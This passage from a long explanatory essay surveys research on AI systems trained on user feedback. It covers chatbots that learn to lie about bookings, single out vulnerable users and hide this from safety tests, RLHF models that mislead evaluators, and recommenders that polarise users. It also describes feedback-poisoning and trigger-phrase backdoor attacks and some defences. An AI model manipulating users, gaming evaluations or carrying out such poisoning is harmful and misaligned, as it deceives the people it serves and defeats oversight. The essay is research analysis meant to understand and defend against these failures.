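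Two of the therapy chatbot's test scores rose by half, which might have led an attentive developer to investigate. But the chatbot that lied about bookings had the same scores as the original, and the one that had learned to target 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The therapy chatbot trained with added safety data beat the original on all three tests, yet it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

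The targeted chatbot passes because the test questions don't contain the notes that set off its harmful replies. In the discussion below the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such notes to the test prompts would make its scores much worse. But a tester would have to know which notes to add, and the experiment with favourite colours shows that the notes could be almost anything.

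Reading a random sample of real conversations avoids that problem but will probably miss the harm when few users are targeted. If a chatbot harms one user in 100,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a case. Outsiders cannot take such a sample. Carroll told the *Washington Post*, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that most users would see only reasonable answers and that only the company could detect the harmful conversations.

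Reading the chatbots' reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. The researchers told trained chatbots to write out their goals in a private scratchpad before answering. Occasionally a chatbot wrote that it was exploiting a weakness, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. One chatbot wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, then concluded that the doctors were wrong. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They had never trained the chatbots on written reasoning, so the distortion came from training on replies alone. They had to use what they describe as a very extreme prompt to get more than vague justifications, so these transcripts may not resemble the reasoning a chatbot would produce unprompted.

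### Safety data and filtering

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in others. As the table shows, the safety data did improve the test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

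The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions the researchers tried eliminated it or was clearly best. In therapy talk, the chatbot still learned to give harmful encouragement, even though the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead. It told one user who wanted a film-festival pass that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. Users who change their minds may never notice that anything went wrong, whereas those with fictitious bookings will eventually find out. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix.

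### Do the simulated users resemble anyone?

The researchers instructed the rating model to imitate people who reward validation, and the chatbot learned to validate, so one objection is that they built the result into the experiment. Williams and colleagues reply that their findings matter as long as a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback. They argue that this is plausible because people like to hear that they are right, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does.

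Evidence from real users supports the first of these reasons. As earlier sections described, Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or actions, and people in experiments preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to apologise. But the reply also depends on the 2% result, and therefore on how clearly a real chatbot could identify gameable users from the information it has about them.

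A chatbot may also learn the quirks of the model that plays the user. It can discover phrasings that draw favourable responses from the simulator without getting better at its task. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than one trained with a more varied user. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation. El and Zou (2025) are more optimistic in *Moloch's Bargain*, citing a growing body of work in which training language models with simulated users has shown promise. Williams and colleagues' chatbots may well have learned some habits that work only on Llama, but hiding a failure and giving people permission to do what they already want plainly work on humans too.

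Some of the settings were also unrealistic because booking tools always failed, and users who took up gambling or skipped their medication reliably enjoyed it. The researchers concede this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. This is a good defence for booking assistance, since a false report of success can earn a chatbot reward even if a real tool fails only sometimes. It is weaker for action advice, where the reward for nudging users depends on the assumption that risky choices turn out well, at least until the conversation ends.

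The researchers also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very dangerous occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because there are only a handful of such cases and those platforms also attract people looking for companionship.

### Larger models and another training method

Eight billion weights was small for a chatbot even in 2024. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, and conclude that harmful strategies emerge in a variety of models that had already been safety-trained. They also argue that the training method matters little, because flawed feedback causes the problem, and that stronger methods would only make manipulation more effective.

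Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested both claims more widely. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on adapted versions of therapy talk, action advice and political questions, in which half the users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies to gameable users became than its replies to other users. In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less than every smaller one). In action advice and politics, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72).

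To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only after they had also stated users' vulnerability in the notes and removed the differences in writing style that had revealed which users were gameable. They interpret this to mean that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but are also better at detecting and exploiting an unstated wish for approval. Most chatbots are general assistants without a therapist's role or a note saying that the user is fragile, so their situation is closer to the original action-advice setting, in which larger models exploited users more.

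The protection in therapy talk came from safety training. Two models with 7 billion weights and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method preserved this protection. It generates five replies to the same message and compares them, so it can reinforce only what the model already tends to write. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data. If Eshuijs and colleagues are right, the method matters more than Williams and colleagues supposed. But the newer runs were also short, with 600 user messages each, and the larger models might have lost their protection with more training.

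Existing safety tests were poor at predicting which models would learn to exploit users. Of the seven tests, only one for sycophancy predicted exploitation well, and only in action advice. It may have done so partly because sycophancy tends to increase with model size, and 11 models are too few to separate the two effects. Models' behavior before training didn't help predict exploitation either. Three Qwen models all treated both groups of users alike at first, but after training, the one with 4 billion weights exploited gameable users more than the smallest models in its family did.

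Language models again supplied both the ratings and the harm scores. The three researchers checked the harm scores by rating 150 replies themselves, and the judge model's scores matched theirs almost as well as their own matched one another. The simulated ratings are less reliable, since a second language model often produced different ones. Models with 14 billion weights, or even Gemma's 27 billion, are also far smaller than the largest in use.

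### People who approved wrong answers

The best evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and 10 students who knew Python had 10 minutes to judge each program.

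The researchers used ordinary reward signals and did nothing to encourage deception. For the reading task, one reward model learned from evaluators' past judgements and another from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators rely on a few simple tests of their own.

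| | Reading, reward from evaluators | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reading reward, people did worse than random guessing. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not getting careless. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' few tests despite its faults. In one example, a faulty program from the trained model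 passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning itself. A technique for detecting deception from a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained on the flawed reward.

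The study concerns factual errors, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on real ratings would encourage an addict or single out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues still regard it as a conservative guide to what user feedback might do, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The evaluators also had a financial reason to be careful, since they earned $3 for each correct reading judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one, while users who press thumbs-up at the end of a chat get nothing for being right.

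## Recommender systems that change the tastes they learn from

Williams and colleagues' chatbots mostly exploited wishes that their simulated users already had. A system that interacts with the same person for months can also change what that person wants, and then learn from the new wishes as if the person had always had them. Researchers have studied this effect, called preference shift, mainly in recommender systems.

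In an invented example, a recommender chooses whether to show a user item A or item B on each of three turns. A gets 0.5 clicks every time. B gets only 0.4 the first time, but seeing it gives the user a taste for it, and it gets 0.9 each time after that.

| Plan | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show A every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Show B every time | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

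A system that looks one step ahead shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A system that plans further ahead shows B, because B loses 0.1 now but gains 0.4 on each later turn. The user's taste affects future clicks, so a system that learns to maximise future clicks learns to change the taste, even if nobody programs it to.

If changing the user lowers reward by $c$ on the first turn and raises it by $g$ on every later one, it increases total reward once the number of turns exceeds $1 + c/g$. Here that is 1.25, so two turns are enough. Discounting future reward makes little difference. Over three turns, B still has the higher total whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ from the Cobot section is above about 0.21, and Cobot used 0.7.

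Looking only one step ahead does not protect completely either. Many recommenders occasionally show random items to gather data. If this one shows B once, the user's taste changes and B then earns 0.9, so the system will keep showing B even though it looks only one step ahead.

### Simulated users with changeable tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a larger version of this example in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user's taste was a direction in degrees, and most users started near 130°. Users tended to pick items that matched their taste, with some randomness. Their choices were less random around 80° and 270°, which made users there easier to please. Users drifted toward tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers took this assumption from an economic model of how people come to like what is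 convenient.

A recommender that planned ahead drove users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same, but much less strongly. The researchers then trained a third version with a penalty, rewarding it for how well items suited each of three tastes: the user's current taste, the taste the user started with, and the taste the user would have developed with a random feed. They call the last of these the natural shift and use it as a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. The table gives the average total value per user of the items chosen, judged by each taste.

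| Judged by | One step ahead | Planning ahead | Planning ahead with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Taste after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The system that planned ahead gave users nothing of value by their original tastes, but it served them better than any other system by their new ones. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the one-step system, which a company would notice. The penalised system's higher sum is unsurprising, since it was trained on that sum.

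A developer can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also tried to predict the shifts before release. They trained a model on 7,500 records of what earlier feeds had shown and what users had picked, then used it to simulate how a new recommender would change tastes. The model ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst one, the unpenalised planner. It estimated that the planner's items were worth 1.28 by users' starting tastes and 2.05 by their natural ones, when both true values were negative. The model also relies on an assumption about how tastes turn into choices, which is hard to check on real people. The random feed is a questionable baseline because it also shifted users' tastes, toward the opposite region from the one the trained systems favoured.

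*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that can change its users' political tastes. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user, for example, at first clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's positions.

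With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist user, whom its posts could not polarise. The same pattern appeared with types of user that the system had not encountered in training.

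A much simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for ten turns and then stayed with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a less polarising one was available. Forbidding the manipulation would therefore have reduced the recommender's reward only slightly in this case.

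They call this behaviour user tampering and define it by comparing the system with the same system trained in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what users later want. If the two would act differently in any situation, the real system exploits user tampering. In the three-turn example, a planner in the imaginary world would show A, so showing B is tampering. The definition doesn't require the change in what users want to be bad, so a language app that learned to awaken an interest in Italian could also meet it.

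The researchers designed both simulations so that changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender. Like Williams and colleagues' simulated users, these simulations don't show how real people would respond.

### What happened on real platforms

In the summer of 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end. They worked without X's cooperation.

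People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right on current issues. Issues that Republicans stress made up 42.5% of their policy priorities, compared with 37.8% for people who stayed on the chronological feed, and 40.9% held a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4%. Across all the questions on policy and news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that these deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

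Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This matches an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one reduced use but did not change political attitudes. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube had also found little sign that algorithms confine people to views like their own. Gauthier and colleagues think that switching an algorithm off can fail to reveal an effect it has already had. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so it still influenced what appeared in their chronological feeds.

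The estimate of the rightward shift comes from about 1,200 people, because only a quarter of the sample had been using the chronological feed, and those who had chosen it may differ from other users. The study also doesn't show that changing users' views increased engagement. People used X more with the algorithm on, but a more entertaining feed would have that effect even if nobody's opinions changed. So the study is good evidence that a feed can change its users' views, but it provides no evidence that the system learned to change them to increase engagement.

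Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied another platform, a short-video service that tried to reduce use by promoting clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The service showed these clips to a random group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

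Luo and colleagues explain this apparent preference shift differently. They argue that many users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had not detected this because it seldom showed them any. The campaign made it show them more, users responded, and it kept recommending related videos. In the three-turn example, B would have earned 0.9 from the start, and the estimate of 0.4 was wrong. Click logs look the same whether a recommender discovers a taste or creates one, so Luo and colleagues compare users who had seen more of this content before the campaign with those who had seen less, and examine how the feed changed afterwards. The distinction matters for blame because a system that discovers a taste has done less to the user than one that creates it, though the difference may not matter to a user who meant to go to sleep.

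### Better by whose standard?

Even if a developer could measure every shift in taste perfectly, it would still be unclear which shifts to prevent, because a user can end up happy with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. In the three-turn example, showing B every time is worth 1.2 by the user's original taste, less than the 1.5 from showing A. By the user's final taste, showing B every time is worth 2.7.

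*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines eight standards for such cases, using two examples with the same numbers. In the first, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob values doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values them at 100 and their absence at −100. If the system stops showing them, his original values return. In the second, Diana is tired, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and values nudges at 100, even for times when she will be tired again.

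If we score each step by Bob's view at the time, influencing him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, while doing nothing earns 30. Diana's totals are the same. The table shows what the system should do for each of them under each standard.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Influence |
| Final | The person at the end | Influence |
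| Initial | The person at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Do nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, counting only the next step | Do nothing |
| Privileged | One self that the designer selects | Depends on the selection |
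| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible self, each of whom must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Do nothing |

Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a system judged only by them would either turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or leave Diana where she is. A designer can get both right by giving priority to Bob's earlier preferences and Diana's later ones, but must decide beforehand which preferences should count.

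The standards also have faults. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks over time come closest to the real-time standard, and that this standard rewards influencing users whenever the changed user yields more reward on average and the system plans far enough ahead. Ordinary RLHF, in which people rate a reply after reading it, resembles the final standard. That standard gives the system even more freedom to influence users because the user's earlier objections don't count, so influencing Bob increases the system's reward even if there is only one step.

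Deferring to the initial self can hold people to views they would have outgrown, even though it seems safer. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. Deferring to the initial self can also make people miserable by steering them toward an old ambition. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that followed his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to stay.

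The natural-shift standard also fails in Derek's case, since he would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone. It also rules out helping people develop in ways they would not have managed by themselves. Requiring the system to leave people's development untouched prevents manipulation but often leaves the system with nothing useful to do. A myopic system avoids long-term manipulation but can still use clickbait, which gets clicks now but erodes trust later. Extending the planning horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored it, but can also make long-term manipulation possible.

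Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that pass, they would choose one that no alternative could improve on for one self without being worse for another. The criterion protects everyone's earlier and later selves, but any one self can veto a policy, so Diana stays on the couch. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. The examples are tiny and the numbers invented, but if anything this strengthens the point, because the difficulty remains even when the designer knows exactly what every self wants.

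### Chatbots and beliefs that circulate

A recommender usually adapts to each user separately, whereas a chatbot company often retrains one model that all its users share. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that retraining a shared model could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. Users tell the chatbot what they think, the model learns these views in training, and the chatbot repeats them to users, who take them as independent confirmation.

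Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people trying to estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes noisy measurements of their own, and these would lead them to the truth if they worked alone. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. Nobody corrects for the fact that the AI's belief already contains their own. The group locks in to a false answer, with probability 1, if

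$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on each round trip from the AI to the people and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.2 and 0.1, it is 2. After ten round trips, the group is counting the AI's first guess 1,024 times, while new measurements add only a small, steady amount of evidence. Below the threshold, the influence of the first guess fades and the measurements determine what the group believes.

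With millions of users, the condition for lock-in would hold even if people hardly trusted the AI. Qiu and colleagues therefore note that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users work against lock-in. The model shows how lock-in could happen, but it can't be used to predict whether lock-in will happen without realistic values for trust.

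They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This convergence is not very surprising, because the instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the world.

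The real data come from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a public website. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the loop narrows people's thinking, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

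The results are mixed. Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could test, although for one of them some other measures of variety showed no clear effect. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not.

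Even a clear decline would not prove lock-in. Someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics may not have changed any beliefs, and a new version might attract different requests because it is better at some tasks. The study also has no comparison group that kept the old version. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised trials, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

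### Influence as a design goal

If a system will influence its users anyway, its designers can try to make it do so deliberately and well. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that keep an estimate of a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and choose actions partly for their effect on these. The agent's reward has one part for the task and another for the person's satisfaction. A robot that detects a person losing confidence might slow down or explain its movements, finishing later but repairing the relationship. Peter Stone, one of the researchers, also helped build Cobot and TAMER.

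Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to shape someone's state of mind for the better can also shape it for the worse, which they call influential inseparability. They argue that ignoring the influence is more dangerous, because a developer can limit only what the system represents. For example, a developer could cap how fast an agent may raise a person's trust. But their proposal includes the incentive to influence people and leaves such safeguards to future work. As they point out, satisfaction depends partly on expectations, so an agent could raise it by keeping expectations low. If satisfaction were simply performance minus expectation, persuading someone to expect two points less would raise it as much as performing two points better.

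In the paper's only experiment, students were told to steer a robot competently or incompetently while others watched. Observers' ratings of the robot's competence correlated strongly with those instructions (0.69). This shows that people notice good driving, but the experiment didn't test an agent that learns to manage people's impressions of it.

The best defense of influence is that teachers, doctors and friends change what people want all the time. A music course can make someone love pieces that used to bore them. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, and they observe that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. So changing people's preferences can't be wrong in itself.

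One difference between teaching and manipulation is the purpose of the influence. A good music teacher also tries to shape a pupil's later tastes, and so would meet the test for user tampering. But the teacher has a goal apart from the pupil's approval, such as teaching the pupil to read a score, and would change course if the lessons were doing harm. A recommender rewarded for clicks gains as much from a harmful new taste as from a good one.

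Openness matters too, because influence that works only while the person is unaware of it is hard to defend as teaching. A teacher's method still works when the teacher explains it to students. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender would probably have less success if left-wing users were told that it was showing them right-wing posts to make them click more on left-wing ones. Openness is not sufficient, though, since a persuasive explanation can itself mislead.

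Consent could settle Diana's case. If she signed up for the trainer when rested and asked it to overrule her when tired, a nudge follows her own plan, and she can still cancel. The numbers in the story don't account for this consent, and Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their formalism can't express a person's wishes about their own future wishes. The consent has to come before the influence, though, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he would gladly agree to more of it.

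## When a few users set out to mislead the system

The users in the earlier sections mostly gave sincere feedback, even when it taught a system something harmful. Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving misleading feedback so that a system learns something its makers did not intend. People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the classic case, though much of what went wrong with it did not require learning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages.

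Tay played a "repeat after me" game, and many of its worst posts just repeated users' own words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, was refused, and then got the remark through the game. Tay also posted captions over pictures that users sent, including one of Hitler. A bot can fail in this way without learning anything. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalls that Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola bot to repost passages from *Mein Kampf* a year earlier.

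Other posts were not repetitions. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay may have learned this from users that day, or put the answer together from text its makers had given it before the launch. BuzzFeed News says that Tay absorbed hate speech through the game and later produced it unprompted, but many of the examples it gives are repetitions. It is therefore plausible but unproven that Tay learned hate speech from users, although its repetition of their words is well documented. A developer can stop the repetition by switching off the game, but a model that has learned a falsehood needs retraining.

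### What an ordinary voter can implant

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested feedback poisoning by an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the replies, but can't see or edit the training data. The model writes the replies, so the attacker can only reinforce something the model has already produced.

In the main experiments, the researchers used KTO, the method for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, to train Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights. The training set held 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 carried the attacker's votes and the rest came from a public dataset. The researchers assembled these votes themselves rather than collecting them through a live service. The attacker's votes promoted one of three things: an invented African animal called a wag, false financial news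 such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, or code that skips checking the identity of the server it connects to. Such code works normally but lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. After training, the researchers asked the model about the subject in two formats. In one, it chose between a sound answer and a poisoned one, and in the other, it answered freely without those options.

| What the votes promoted | Model chose it from two options | Model produced it in free answers |
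|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after, depending on the version of the attack | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% |

A model that picks at random between two options scores 50%, so scores of 51% and 53% mean that the model chose the sound answer and the poisoned one about equally often. That is bad, but it falls short of consistently choosing the falsehood. Only the 65% and 80.7% scores show a clear lean toward it. The invented animal and the false news mostly did not appear in free answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes among 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of free answers, but no ordinary user could supply half of a company's feedback.

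Insecure code was the exception and the most worrying result. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour a model is already capable of than to make it contradict what it has learned. The formula in the first section is consistent with this, because training multiplies the probability a reply already has. If training multiplied the odds of a reply by 13.5, for example, a coding habit that appears 10% of the time would rise to 60%, while a false claim that the model makes once in a million answers would still appear only about once in 74,000.

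The paper also reports much higher figures, 97% when the model chose between two options and 93% in free answers. The researchers got these by putting false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The results are evidence that preference tuning can change what a model states as fact as well as its style. They don't show what a user can achieve by voting, and the difference between the two methods is largest for free answers.

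The effect was also much weaker with DPO. The paper gives 11% for choices between two options and 5% for free answers, but it is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. The same attack reached 65% with KTO, so Hillel and colleagues are generous in calling the results comparable. The DPO results suggest that the vulnerability isn't limited to KTO, but also that the choice of method may matter a great deal.

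The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed in any of these experiments. A developer relying on such a test would have had no reason to hold back the update.

### Why honest votes may fail to dilute bad ones

The many honest votes on a popular service can drown out a few dishonest ones if they concern the same question. Suppose a company trains on a million votes and an attacker casts 100 of them, or 0.01%. On a question that 10,000 other people have rated, the attacker has about 1% of the votes. On a question about an obscure animal that only 20 other people have rated, the attacker has 83%. The other 999,880 votes concern topics such as recipes, emails and homework, so they do little to correct a false claim about the animal.

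Hillel and colleagues found that with 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial headline 73% of the time. They hypothesize that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary votes push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them.

A different kind of attack provides stronger evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, though 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents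 made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The comparison with voting is loose, because these attackers wrote the training examples themselves, which a voter can't do. A trigger phrase is also the extreme case of an obscure topic, since no honest example contains it and none can contradict what the attackers' examples taught the model. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. Still, these results make more believable the earlier guess that the number of gameable users matters more than their share.

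### Would it work on a commercial chatbot?

Nobody has shown publicly that a few users could mislead a company's deployed system through their feedback. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and they note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate. Two hundred votes from one account for the same odd claim should be fairly easy to notice if someone checks for them.

Companies may also use votes differently. Meta and OpenAI combined users' reactions with other rewards, and Meta first trained a reward model on them. A false claim about wags might then earn a high score, but reinforcement learning can reinforce the claim only if the model produces it during training, and the model seldom did so in free answers. This could make invented facts harder to implant, but it offers less protection against insecure code, which models write anyway. The effect of model size is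 also unknown. The researchers could induce GPT-5 to write the kind of false reply that an attacker would vote for, so a stronger model does not block the first step of the attack. However, they could not train GPT-5 on the votes to see the effect.

### Limiting each user's weight

The simplest defence is to cap how much one person can change. Cobot did this by keeping a separate policy for each user. In a shared model, a developer could count one vote per person on each topic. The attacker with 100 votes on the obscure question would then have one vote in 21, or about 5%. With 100 accounts, though, the attacker would again have 83% of the votes, so the cap depends on the company's ability to spot fake accounts. A cap also discards information from honest enthusiasts, who may be the only people who know anything about an obscure topic.

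A cap doesn't stop people from exaggerating. Suppose five users rate how formal they want an assistant to be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true wishes are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5. If the last user claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to what that user really wants. The median, or middle value, stays at 5, so the user gains nothing by lying. But sincere wishes can also fail to move the median. If three users wanted 5 and two truly wanted 10, the median would still be 5, while the average would be 7.

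A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that one strategic rater among $k$ can be enough to produce a badly misaligned policy. But they also prove that any strategyproof method must perform $k$ times worse than the best policy. They propose a cautious algorithm based on medians that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the number of people and the amount of data increase, provided the data cover the relevant cases well enough.

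### Detecting unreliable raters

A developer can also try to identify which users to trust. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a study from Meta, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from a simulated mixture of honest users and trolls. Half the users were trolls, and ordinary trolls mislabelled 80% of their messages.

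To filter the data, the developer trains a model on part of it, uses that model to predict the labels in the rest, and treats a label as suspicious if it differs from the prediction. A filter can then drop single labels, drop every label from users whose labels differ too often from the predictions, or do both. The table gives the final model's error rate for each filter. In the last column, the trolls wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always labelled them safe.

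| Filter | Honest users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half trolls with subtle unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drops single labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drops whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Does both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

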